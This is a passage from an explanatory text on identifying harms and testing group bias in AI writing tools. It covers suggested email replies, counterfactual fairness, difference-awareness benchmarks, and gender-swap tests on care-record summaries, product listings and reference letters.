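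People who live with a harm can help make a list of harms more specific. For *DisaBench*, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft held five online workshops with more than 100 disabled people, while red-teaming specialists tested several models. Together, the participants and specialists identified problems that general lists cover only in broad terms, such as pity, worse answers once a user mentions a disability, and replies that reinforce a harmful pattern of thought. For example, someone who feels unsafe leaving the house may ask for everything that could go wrong outside, and a complete answer makes the fear worse.

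The team then wrote 175 prompts and tried them on three models from 2024 and 2025. Even among prompts not meant to provoke a bad answer, 13.9% got a harmful one. The team had aimed each prompt at a particular harm, so this figure doesn't measure the rate in everyday use. The two people who rated each answer disagreed on 27% of them, and on pity they agreed little more often than chance would predict. A workshop can therefore list pity as a harm without settling which sentences are pitying. The participants came through a network for disabled employees, which probably left out many people who cannot find work.

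A team can also look at what has gone wrong elsewhere. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that searches 2,034 past incidents for ones relevant to a new product. For an email marketing service, it found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The 21 people who tried the tool rated their own risk plans higher afterwards, but there was no control group, so the improvement may have come from spending more time on the plan. Their feedback on what was missing is more informative. The tool had compared products by eight features, such as technology and target users, and Tang and colleagues added 13 more in response, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

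An LLM can also compile a list from what people post online, as in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used Reddit. The list is easy to update, but Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. According to the paper, the list probably underrepresents harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities.

None of these studies compared workshops, affected communities and LLM-written lists on the same product, so they don't show which finds the most harms. They do suggest that an LLM can supply unfamiliar cases with little effort, provided that someone reads them critically, and that affected people can say which cases matter and what is missing. If a team can do only one, talking to affected people seems the better choice for a product whose users differ greatly from its developers.

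### An example: email reply suggestions

Smart Reply, the feature that offered three short answers to an email, is a good example because its engineers described each part. The people affected include the user who sees the suggestions, the person who gets the reply, anyone either message mentions, and people whose mail never gets suggestions.

The first part was a filter that decided whether to suggest anything. Kannan and colleagues trained it to predict whether the user would answer from a phone, using the message's words and signals such as whether the sender was in the user's address book. If the filter lets through news of a death, a grieving user may see three cheerful replies. If it blocks too many messages, some people lose a convenience. The engineers thought it might be worth suggesting slightly too often, because the cost of an unused suggestion is "quite low". That is true of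 a lunch invitation but not of a message about a death. The filter handled hundreds of millions of messages a day. If 200 million arrived and 11% got suggestions, a fault in one of every million of those cases would still affect 22 people a day.

Before the filter ran, software removed greetings and sign-offs and replaced names and rare words with placeholders. The network's input therefore didn't show whether a message began "Dear Dr Okafor" or "Hey", which is a useful clue to how formal a reply should be.

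Next came the fixed set of replies, which software had sorted by intent, starting from about 100 intents the engineers defined by hand. Because only frequent sentences qualified, expressions common in a smaller community could be left out. The raters checked only meaning, so they could also approve a reply that referred to an unnamed doctor as a man by default.

The last part varied the choices by allowing only one reply per intent and applying the rule that put a refusal alongside a clear yes. The rule made it easier to say no, but a short refusal can offend the person who receives it. A remedy for one harm can therefore cause another, which the team should also list. Kannan and colleagues judged the step partly by clicks, which fell by about 7.5% without it, but clicks don't measure how recipients felt.

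To protect privacy, the engineers could see only aggregate statistics on sentences that many users had written. They acknowledged that this made quality harder to check. It also prevented them from reading real exchanges to find insensitive suggestions, so this kind of harm needs a study outside the product.

### What people objected to in suggested replies

For *I Can't Reply with That*, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company about suggested email replies that had bothered them or might bother them. From the interviews and other sources, they defined seven kinds of problem and assembled 132 pairs of emails and replies. Most of the replies came from a working email service, some with small edits.

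The problems were replies that clashed with the mood of the email ("That's too bad" in answer to a clean bill of health), replies that were confused, rude, unprofessional, or excessively positive, and replies that assumed someone's gender or used phrases from a particular culture. The researchers made 12 versions of each email and reply pair by varying who had sent the email, from a supervisor to a sibling, and whether it had a greeting and a sign-off. Six people rated each version, giving 9,504 ratings from 259 judges, who could also rewrite the reply and explain why.

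The judges found replies that clashed with the mood the least appropriate, even worse than rude ones. They were slightly less willing to send a reply unchanged to a supervisor (35.6%) than to a parent (39.6%). When they rewrote replies, they were about seven times as likely to add words as to remove them, and they lengthened the rude ones the most. People often wanted to soften a refusal or give a reason, and a three-word suggestion has no room for either.

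Replies that assumed a gender scored well on average, so a team that looked only at the ratings would have dropped them from the list. But in more than 80 of the written explanations, judges objected to the assumption, for example by asking how the writer knew that the person was a "she". The interviews had gaps too. Only one interviewee mentioned that suggestions were very positive, while the judges often toned down gushing replies. Interviewees cared about greetings, which made almost no difference in the experiment. These differences are a good reason to use more than one method.

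The judges were English speakers in North America, and the researchers collected no other information about them. Some judges couldn't make sense of the Australian phrase "She'll be right!", which shows how North Americans react to it but not whether an Australian would miss it if it were left out. The researchers chose replies likely to cause trouble, so the study can't show how often a real product offends. *One-Size-Fits-All* (2023) examines what people want from suggestions when the writer's identity changes.

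Robertson and colleagues separate harm to the user who sees a bad suggestion from harm to the recipient if the user sends it. A suggestion that clashes with bad news can hurt both, and the judges objected to it most strongly, so it belongs at the top of the list. Wrong assumptions about gender also rank high, because they can insult someone who sees neither message. A team might leave out the slow spread of American email manners, on the grounds that no test before release could detect it, but it should record the omission.

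The list has to change with the product. Gmail now offers replies that Google's Gemini model writes to match the tone and style of the user's past emails. Nobody can check every reply in advance, as raters could when replies came from a fixed set. Robertson and colleagues had warned that personalisation might carry phrases meant for family into work email, or encourage women to hedge because many women already do. Users can edit the text before sending it. The feature requires the account language to be English.

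### How the list changes with the product

The same five steps give quite different results for other products.

| Product | People besides the user | Harm to consider first | What a team may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email reply suggestions | The recipient and anyone mentioned | A cheerful reply to bad news | Expressions missing from the suggestions |
| Care-record summary | The patient, relatives and the next carer | An omitted need, so that the patient gets less care | Patients may never see the summary |
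| Shop's product description | Shoppers and the people shown as typical buyers | A false safety claim, such as "nut-free" | Stereotypes in harmless-sounding phrases, such as "perfect for busy mums" |
| General chatbot | Anyone the user asks about or advises | Dangerous advice to someone whose situation changes the right answer | Uses that nobody planned |

Professionals may read a care summary because they don't have time for the full record, so they are unlikely to notice an omission. Shoppers can spot mistakes in a product description more easily because they can compare the text with the product, but they may discover too late that a "nut-free" claim is false.

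The first step is hard for a chatbot because there is no single use to describe. One solution is to divide life into areas and make a list for each. Kim and colleagues used seven, including work, healthcare, education and independent living. In one of their examples, a blind person asks how to fry an egg and the chatbot suggests touching the hot pan. Their seven areas of life, 12 categories of harm and five areas of disability give 420 combinations. Their 175 prompts cover fewer than half of these, and the combinations only concern disability. A team assessing a product this general will have to record most of the possible harms as left out.

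## Deciding whether output should differ between groups

A tester can't learn what a good result looks like from a list of possible harms. Suppose a reply tool suggests "Congratulations, man!" when Tony reports a promotion and "Congratulations!" when Annie does. Someone has to decide whether this difference is a fault before anyone counts how often it happens.

A team that expects invariance wants the system to behave identically for every social group, so it would call this a fault. A team that expects adaptation wants the behaviour to vary with the group or its way of speaking, and might accept it. The same team can want invariance for job references like Amina's and Daniel's and adaptation for a leaflet on parental leave that two fathers may read.

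### Invariance as a formula

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave invariance a precise form. They were thinking of predictions, such as an insurer's estimate of a driver's risk of an accident. In their definition, a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let $p(v)$ be the probability of the prediction $y$ if the person's attribute were $v$:

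$$p(v)=P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow v}(U)=y \mid X=x,\,A=a)$$

Counterfactual fairness requires that $p(a)=p(a')$. The symbols have these meanings:

- $A$ is the protected attribute, such as race. This person's actual value is $a$, and $a'$ is any other value.
- $X$ is everything else that the system can observe about the person, and $x$ is its value here.
- $U$ is the set of relevant background facts that nobody observes, such as how aggressively the person drives.
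- $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, and $y$ is one value it might take.
- $A\leftarrow v$ means setting the attribute to some value $v$ and letting everything that depends on it change too.
- The vertical bar means "given that".

Here $p(a)$ is the probability of the prediction $y$ for the person as they are, and $p(a')$ is its probability for the same person, with the same background, if their race were $a'$ instead. The two probabilities must be equal for every $y$ and every $a'$.

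Deleting race from the data does not guarantee fair treatment. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and to have more accidents. People of a certain race also tend to drive red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the colour of the car will overcharge people of that race. In a simple linear version of the example, the insurer can correct this by using race as well as colour, because race accounts for the red cars that have nothing to do with aggression. Finding this correction requires a causal model, an account of what influences what, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying one is a strong assumption.

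The formula is harder to apply to text. Rickman (2025) points out in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* that the formula was meant for outputs that are easy to compare, such as insurance premiums. An LLM samples at random, so $y$ can't be an exact text. It also shouldn't be one, since "She should book a follow-up" and "He should book a follow-up" give the same advice.

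Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore rewrite the condition. Let $x$ and $x'$ now be two requests that differ only in an identity cue, and let $H(Y)$ be what matters in a response $Y$: its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. For every such behaviour $h$, invariance requires that

$$P(H(Y)=h \mid x)\approx P(H(Y)=h \mid x')$$

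The equation now requires only approximate equality, so somebody must decide how large a difference is acceptable. $H$ is a bigger problem because, as Demir and colleagues concede, it has no general form for open-ended text. In training, they replace it with scores from a model that rates responses.

The input also differs, because a text generator often receives a cue, such as a name, and no record of the attribute itself. Swapping "Amina" for "Emily" leaves her school, neighbourhood and way of writing unchanged, whereas in Kusner and colleagues' formula anything that depends on the attribute changes with it. A counterfactual test, which changes only the cue, therefore covers less than the formula does. Some swaps also fail to produce a comparable person, which is why Rickman left out care records that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence.

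### What reply systems did

The formula rests on the assumption that people want invariance. *One-Size-Fits-All*, by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, examines that assumption using suggested replies to messages. It reports five case studies, each varying one kind of language that people associate with identity.

| Case study | What varied | Example |
|---|---|---|
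| Names | More than 240 first names | "Annie got promoted" |
| Parental roles | Mom, Mommy, Dad and Daddy, compared with Jennifer and Michael | "Best, Mom" |
| Countries | 226 country names | "I am traveling home to Serbia" |
| African American English | Multiple negation, and "be" for repeated actions | "we be having so much fun" |
| Informal web text | Stretched words, unusual capitals, repeated punctuation | "Helllllpppp" |

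The researchers sent these messages to three systems. Google's ML Kit suggested replies in chats, and another system suggested replies to emails. Messaging apps used both at the time, and both chose replies from a curated set. The third, DialoGPT, wrote its own replies, with no filter.

When the feature changed, some replies became incoherent, for example by parroting the message. Others differed in warmth ("So proud of you!" or "So happy for you!"), in formality ("Yup" or "Yes"), or in length and detail. Some contained assumptions about people, as in "I'll ask my wife", or about their interests, such as going to the beach.

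For the vast majority of countries, at least one system suggested no reply when a message named the country. The name Adolph and the spelling "freeeezing" had the same effect. The researchers connect this with guardrails such as blocklists, which stop a system from answering when certain words appear. Presumably, the aim was to prevent offensive remarks about countries. But a user who gets suggestions for a message about travelling home loses them by naming one of those countries. The researchers didn't report how often each kind of difference occurred, so a team can use their categories to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how common it is.

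### What people expected

The researchers then showed pairs of replies to 491 people in the United States, recruited through the crowdwork site Clickworker. Participants chose the reply they would send unedited, gave reasons for rejecting the other, and said whether the system should have hidden it. They could also write a better reply. Finally, they said whether suggestions should never, sometimes or always adapt to the feature in question.

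In a pilot version of this experiment, judges decided whether a reply suited one message better than another. Some marked replies down because the message contained a "bad" or unusual name, or because they thought its African American English was ungrammatical. The researchers changed the question because these judges were rating the sender.

Judges were more willing to see systems adapt to writing style than to names. They were split on dialect, with similar shares answering "never" and "always". The 14 judges who spoke African American English were 21.6% more likely to favour adapting at least sometimes. The researchers suggest that people who don't need adaptation themselves may not see a problem with invariance. This is plausible, but with 14 people, about three answers could account for the gap. The pattern was also reversed for informal text, as the 41 judges who wrote informally were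 26.8% less likely to want systems always to adapt to it.

Judges' choices didn't always match their beliefs. About two in five judges in the names study thought a system should never infer gender from a name, and they were 7.6 times more likely than the rest to oppose any adaptation to names. Some judges in the parental-roles study thought "Dad" reveals a gender more clearly than "Michael" does. Yet judges preferred stereotypical pronouns for Michael and Jennifer about as often (41.1%) as for parents (43.9%).

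The judges' choices did support some adaptation. They found informal replies unusable in 9.5% of cases when the message was casual, compared with 28.6% when it was less casual. They also often preferred no reply to a bad guess. In the names study, when they found a reply unusable because it treated the sender as a parent ("Yes, all good Mom"), they wanted it hidden 80.7% of the time.

All the judges were English speakers in one country, and they saw isolated messages with no history between the correspondents. The judges' reasons are more useful to a team than the percentages, because the team can check whether a reason applies to its own product.

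### The reasons for adapting, tried on messages

Many judges wanted replies to follow social norms. One message ends "I won a soccer game. Best, Dad", and one of the replies was "I'm so happy to hear that, man!" A judge replaced "man" with "Dad", since most people wouldn't address their father as a peer. Using "Dad" requires no new assumption about the sender, because he signed the message that way. Norms are less helpful for choosing a tone. One judge thought it might be bad to be too informal with a father, while another thought slang was fine with family.

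Cultural difference is a weaker reason to vary the output, at least for the message in which someone from Eritrea is in town and proposes a meeting. A judge rejected the reply "Sure, sounds cool" because a person with another native language might not understand "cool". But the message is in fluent English, and a person's country is poor evidence of how much slang they know. If "cool" might confuse a stranger, it would be better to reply more plainly to every stranger, which keeps the output invariant across groups.

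Other judges wanted replies to use relevant information. "I'm sure it'll be fun" barely answers the question "What will I be doing in Eritrea while visiting family?" One judge suggested a safari. It is right for a system to adapt its reply to a country it knows something about, but the safari looks like a guess based on a general idea of Africa, since most judges had never come across Eritrea and the traveller was going to see relatives. A system with little data on Eritrea could easily make the same guess. Another judge thought that Serbia was cold, possibly confusing it with Siberia.

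The last main reason for adapting was to match the other person's writing style. For the message "I forgot which meeting I should moderate. Helllllpppp", a judge changed the reply "Ok, will do!" to "No worries, I'll call you asap!" because the stretched spelling showed urgency, which a good reply takes into account.

Matching the user's language is riskier with dialect, which a system can understand without writing in it. One message began "I ain't taking no bus to come meet you", and a judge who didn't speak African American English rewrote the reply as "No big, I gotta car". From a machine, this could come across as mockery, and the user may never talk that way. Nearly all the replies that judges wrote to such messages avoided imitating the dialect.

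### The reasons for invariance, tried on messages

The risk of false assumptions is a very good reason for invariance in short replies. If a colleague writes "Kalen got promoted", the reply "I'm so happy for him!" may be wrong, because the message doesn't indicate Kalen's gender. "That's great news!" avoids the risk and works just as well. Even a correct guess can bother people, and some judges found it "creepy" when a system inferred personal details from indirect evidence.

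Some judges took a prescriptive view and wanted every suggestion to be in correct, standard English. But people disagree about what is correct, so this rule does not settle which replies are neutral. In reply to a message that Kalen had sent an email, one judge rejected "Yes, I'll thank them" as bad grammar, though "them" avoids a guess about Kalen's gender. The judge's own version, "thanks", also avoids the guess by leaving the pronoun out.

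Other judges doubted that systems could adapt well. Suppose a student writes "I be very tired after school", meaning that this usually happens. A system that takes it to mean "I am tired now" might suggest an early night, so a bland reply such as "I understand" is safer. This concern is sensible but may not last, because the three systems were far weaker than current LLMs, and a team can test whether its own system reads the sentence correctly. The worry about Kalen will remain, because even a better model cannot establish a person's gender from a name.

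### When equal treatment is the mistake

A system writing an email can usually give a bland reply that treats everyone alike, but in some other uses an answer that does so is false. For example, the US compulsory draft applies to men but not to women, so a chatbot that tells a brother and sister they have the same obligation misinforms one of them.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has largely neglected cases where output should differ between groups. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rested on the idea that any difference between groups is a fault. A model can do well on such a benchmark by ignoring groups altogether. The researchers count the racially diverse Nazis in pictures generated by Google's Gemini among the results of this way of thinking.

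Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive questions, which have factual answers, from normative ones, which depend on values. One descriptive question is whether a shop that bans headwear can refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer differs for the two because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. Another is which religious groups in a given country have a reasonable claim to asylum. Whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts is a normative question. Some tests, such as completing the sentence "The woman worked as", fit neither category because they leave open whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

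Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly does so in 200 of the other 1,000. Its "difference awareness" is 600/1,000 = 0.6. Its "contextual awareness", which falls when the model wrongly distinguishes between groups, is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75.

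The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored nearly perfectly on older fairness benchmarks but seldom got above 0.75 on either of the new measures. In three of the larger models, instructions to avoid bias nearly always reduced difference awareness. For example, when told to be fair, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay attention to group differences raised difference awareness on the normative questions but also led models to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

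The normative questions are open to objection. For example, people who oppose affirmative action will not accept that "no additional effort is needed" is a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues anticipate this and let users choose the question sets whose values they share. The descriptive questions are harder to dispute, but the legal ones cover only US law as of the end of 2024.

The scores also depend heavily on wording. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), the difference awareness of Gemma 2 9B on the affirmative-action questions ranges from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 prompt combinations. A single score is therefore weak evidence of what a model can recognise.

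In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation for the low scores, which is that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier answer. They had ten models decide whether a case called for equal or different treatment before answering the question. On the four normative sets, this method produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and set. However, correcting a model's first decision did not always improve its final answer. The case against treating everyone alike holds under either explanation, since a wrong answer about the draft is still wrong if the model had the knowledge but failed to use it.

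### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

A team that builds a tool for rent letters can settle these questions for that one use, but a general chatbot has too many uses for its developers to do this for each one. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that no general-purpose model can meet the established technical criteria of fairness across all its uses.

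They argue that an LLM cannot be unaware of social groups, because its training text is full of references to them and removing these would damage the text. In their example, a story about a woman who finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal makes no sense without her origin.

Whether a system should use information about gender or sex also depends on the task. A lender may need to exclude gender from a decision, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex, and someone writing an email about tensions between men and women at work needs a system that can handle the subject. Removing this information to suit the lender would make the system work badly for the other two. Counterfactual fairness also requires a causal model, which is often hard to establish even for a single task. Even if a team solved these problems, two models that are each fair can form an unfair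 product when one feeds its output to the other.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this argument, because Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop it mathematically and that new frameworks might avoid the difficulties. But they argue convincingly that no fixed rule about gender or race suits every use, so nobody should call a model fair without naming the use. Testing particular uses is still worthwhile, and they recommend it.

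Another reply is that a model could learn which standard applies, and Demir and colleagues tried to teach a small model to do this. They built about 2,500 pairs of requests that differed only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male), and sorted them into three classes. Cooking instructions should be the same for a black and a white user, so that pair is "invariant". A list of notable female filmmakers should differ from a list of male ones, so that pair is "dependent". Advice before a blind date is "agnostic", meaning either approach is acceptable.

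Ordinary post-training, with a second model scoring the responses, made the small model more helpful but widened the gaps between groups. The scoring model contributed to this by giving identical responses higher scores when the request mentioned a white or male person. Demir and colleagues then added a penalty for unequal scores, but only for the invariant pairs. According to the LLMs that graded the results, responses to those pairs became more even than under ordinary training, and the model still used race and gender where they were relevant.

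The success was only partial. On a test of yes-or-no decisions, the gap between groups was as large as under ordinary training. The model also got fewer questions right when the correct answer distinguished between groups. The experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, so it is far from a general answer to Anthis and colleagues.

### Writing the standard down

A team should record its chosen standard for each feature and each use. One sentence in this form is enough: "When [feature] appears in [use], [these parts of the output] must stay the same and [these parts] may or must change, because [reason]." "The system treats all genders fairly" is too vague, because two testers could apply it in opposite ways. The table gives some possible entries.

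| Use and feature | Must stay the same | May or must change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email replies: a person's name | Warmth, formality, and whether a reply appears | The name itself may change | A name does not establish gender or background |
| Email replies: a sign-off such as "Dad" | Whether a reply appears | The reply may repeat the sender's word | The sender chose it |
| Support chatbot: dialect | Accuracy, and how many attempts the customer needs | The chatbot may switch style if the customer asks | Everyone needs the same help, and imitation can offend |
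| Care-record summary: gender | Which needs appear, and how plainly | Pronouns and sex-specific conditions must change | The summary may affect how much care someone gets |
| Legal chatbot: religion | Tone and thoroughness | The answer must state any legal difference | The law distinguishes between the cases |

Demir and colleagues' labelling policy requires anyone who labels a pair "dependent" to cite the specific content that should differ. A team can do the same, and keep the substance of the output constant if nobody can name what should change. Where either approach is acceptable, the entry should say so, and testers should not count a difference as a fault.

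The reason also determines who can challenge the entry. If the reason is a fact or a law, the team should give the source and date so somebody can correct the entry when the law changes. If the reason is a value, the entry should name the person who made the decision and say whether they asked people with the feature. The team should also write the entry before seeing any test results, because a difference is easy to justify afterwards.

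Features can also conflict. In *One-Size-Fits-All*, some judges put the style of a message ahead of the sender's role, while others thought the role should affect how a system responds to style. If a message full of slang ends "Best, Mom", the team has to decide whether the style or the role matters more and record the decision in the entry.

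## Testing how a system writes about people

Suppose a team decides that a summary of a care record must mention the same needs, equally plainly, whether the record is about a man or a woman. The team could check this with a counterfactual test, changing only the person's gender in each record and comparing the summaries. Rickman ran such a test on the records of older people in London and described it in enough detail for another team to copy.

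### Making the pairs

Rickman started with the records of 3,046 older adults from one local authority, written between 2010 and 2020. He took each person's "pen portrait", a social worker's description of their needs, and kept the 2,030 portraits that had at least 200 words. Then he removed near-duplicates, texts of more than 500 words (which his computer could not handle) and texts that would not make sense with the gender changed.

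He next asked Llama 3, one of the models he was going to test, to copy each text exactly, though in practice it also corrected spelling and punctuation. He then had it write a gender-swapped version of each copy. If he had swapped the originals directly, the swapped versions would have had fewer typing errors than the originals, and the summaries might have differed for that reason.

An LLM that rewrites a whole note may also make changes that nobody asked for. Rickman therefore used a program to split both versions into sentences and count the words in each, leaving out words such as "man" and "woman". He dropped every pair whose counts didn't match. This check would miss one word swapped for another, such as "sturdy" for "frail". But he also reports that the words he later counted by theme appeared equally often in the two sets of texts.

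He was left with 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. Four models summarised them: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and, for comparison, BART and T5, both from 2019. Each model summarised both versions of every text at six length limits, for a total of 29,616 summaries (617 × 2 × 4 × 6).

### Testing the sentiment tools

Rickman considered three ready-made tools that score how positive or negative a text is. Before using them on the summaries, he tested them on the paired inputs. The two versions in each pair describe the same circumstances, so they should get the same score.

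One tool, based on a model called DistilBERT, gave significantly different scores to texts that were identical apart from gender, so the researcher discarded it. Other teams should be most careful to copy this step, because the tool could have made a fair model look biased or hidden a real bias that ran in the opposite direction to its own.

The other two tools, Regard and SiEBERT, passed the check, but their scores hardly agreed. The correlation was 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Regard rated longer summaries as more positive, while SiEBERT rated them as more negative.

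The sentiment measures rated Gemma's summaries about women as more positive than its summaries about men. A summary also scores as more positive when it leaves out a health problem, such as a chest infection, so this result may not be a bias in women's favour. Sentiment scores can show that the summaries differ, but a tester has to read the summaries to see who is worse off.

### Counting words

Rickman chose four themes after reading a sample of the records. He used Llama 3 and Gemma to find words for each theme in the original texts, then edited the resulting lists by hand. The table shows how often those words appeared in the two newer models' summaries.

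| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language, such as "rude" | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 15,065 − 14,391 = 674 more physical-health words for men, a difference of 4.7%. To see whether chance could explain this, start from what an unbiased model would do on average, which is to split the 29,456 words equally, with 14,728 for each gender. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the real counts are from that split:

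$$\chi^2=\frac{(15065-14728)^2}{14728}+\frac{(14391-14728)^2}{14728}\approx 15.4$$

If only chance were at work, a value this large would turn up about 9 times in 100,000 (*p* ≈ 0.00009).

Rickman made 16 such comparisons, one for each theme and model. Even if the models were unbiased, 16 comparisons at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05 would produce 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 false alarms on average. He therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank, and then adjusts the corrected values where needed to keep them in order. The physical-health result ranks first, so its corrected value is 0.00009 × 16/1, or about 0.001. Gemma's difference on physical appearance ranks fourth, so its corrected value is 0.0033 × 16/4, or about 0.013. Both are still below 0.05, as is the corrected value for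 mental health. None of Llama 3's differences is close to the threshold.

The calculation exaggerates the certainty because it treats every word as separate evidence, even though one record about a stroke can supply dozens of health words. The average difference is also small. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so the 674 extra words average about one word for every five or six summaries of men.

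The changes are clearer in individual words. For these, Rickman counted a difference only if it passed both a corrected test like the one above and a regression that accounted for which record each summary came from. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were about men. It used "despite" more often for women (753 times, against 478 for men), typically to say that a woman was managing well despite her impairments.

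In one pair of summaries, the man's said he went into hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned the fall and "subsequent health complications". In another pair, also based on a single record, the man's summary described a complex medical history and the woman's described her as living alone in a town house.

These differences arose mostly because Gemma left things out of the women's summaries, not because it invented illnesses for men. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms in all 29,616 summaries and their source texts, and found only 18 terms that a model had made up, 11 of them about women.

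Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or individual words. However, it had also written both versions of every input, and it is unclear whether summarising its own prose made the task easier. Rickman mentions other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia material, so a good result on care records doesn't carry over to other tasks.

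No social worker used these summaries to make a decision, so the study can't show that any woman received less care. It also can't show how current models behave, since it tested small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma from 2024.

### Product descriptions

Product descriptions describe the intended buyers as well as the products. In *Understanding Gender Bias in AI-Generated Product Descriptions*, Kelly, Tahaei and colleagues (2025) studied eBay, where sellers can have a model write their listings.

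Kelly and colleagues began by looking for problems they might not have thought of. Twenty annotators went through 10,000 generated descriptions and flagged 7,527 as potentially biased, partly because they misunderstood the instructions. For example, they counted "great for any baseball fan" as excluding people. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to narrow these to 120, and four experts commented on 30 each. The researchers sorted the comments into six kinds of gender bias, then searched for them in 50,000 descriptions from each of two models that eBay had used, GPT-3.5 and one of eBay's own.

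Assumptions about body size appeared in 14.3% of the clothing descriptions by eBay's model and 10.1% of those by GPT-3.5. For example, one description called a size 4 dress "a great fit for most". A counterfactual test could easily miss these assumptions, because a model passes if it makes the same ones about men's and women's clothes.

Stereotypes about who buys a product were much rarer. In the two sets of 50,000, the researchers found 45 and 43 descriptions that added a gender the seller had not given, such as one that said a baby bottle was for busy mothers. The rate among products with no stated gender must be somewhat higher, because the 50,000 also include clothes that sellers had labelled as men's or women's.

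Descriptions of men's products were more likely to urge people to buy, with phrases such as "order today". GPT-3.5 included such phrases in 27.0% of descriptions for men's products and 21.5% for women's, and eBay's model in 24.2% and 21.3%. But men's and women's listings contain different goods, which may explain some of the gap.

To rule out this explanation for other differences, Kelly and colleagues took 50 products and paired each with a copy that differed only in the gender of the department. They generated 500 descriptions per pair with each model, hid the gendered words, and trained a simple program to guess which department a description came from. The program was right more than 90% of the time. For one pair of children's jeans, the words that identified the boys' version included "adventure" and "toughest", while those for the girls' version included "flattering" and "silhouette".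 The researchers chose these products from descriptions that the experts had already criticised, so 90% is not an estimate for eBay as a whole.

### Recommendation letters

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, tested reference letters written by ChatGPT and Alpaca, a smaller model. Some requests gave little more than a name, age and gender, which shows what a model fills in by default. Others included a short biography, as a real user might.

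The researchers calculated an odds ratio for individual words. Suppose "confident" makes up 20 of the 1,000 adjectives in men's letters and 10 of the 1,000 in women's. The ratio is (20/980) ÷ (10/990) ≈ 2, so the odds of finding the word are about twice as high in a man's letter. They also measured what share of sentences was formal, positive or "agentic" (presenting someone as a person who leads and gets things done). They analyzed statements that the biography didn't support separately, because statements the model invents may be more stereotyped than the rest of the letter.

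The letters differed significantly by gender. In one example, ChatGPT described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of the community and Joseph as a "natural leader". *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) summarises the pattern as more words about warmth for women and more about achievement for men. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate 2024 study that found much the same in letters by GPT-3.5.

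A newer test, *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation for Applicants* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026), didn't find this pattern. The researchers wrote 30 requests for letters supporting applicants for training in orthopaedic surgery, each in two versions, one about Hannah and one about Eric. They gave all 60 to ChatGPT-5.0 in October 2025 and used software to count the words in the letters by category. Agentic words made up 2.15% of the men's letters and 2.11% of the women's. Communal words, which describe warmth and cooperation, made up 0.88% and 0.86%, respectively.

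The researchers nevertheless conclude that the letters contain "systematic" gender differences. The women's letters had more auxiliary verbs, more personal pronouns and more words about communication. When the researchers repeated the test with the name Alex and changed only the pronouns, those three differences disappeared, but a new one appeared in words about helping others.

This looks a lot like chance. Each run compared 30 measures, excluding male and female words, two categories that were bound to differ. A fair model would produce on average 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms per run, or three in total. Mao and colleagues found four and report no correction for multiple comparisons. The smallest *p*-value in either run was 0.003, and Rickman's correction raises it to 0.003 × 30 = 0.09, above the 0.05 threshold.

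The study doesn't show that ChatGPT-5.0 is fair either. With 30 pairs, it could reliably detect only medium or large differences, as the researchers acknowledge. Counting types of words would also miss an omission like the one in Amina's reference. To find one, a tester would need to list the facts in each request and check whether the letter includes them.

*AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women* (Reese, 2025) reports on a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT made hypothetical women younger and less experienced when it wrote their résumés.

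### Stories that leave gender open

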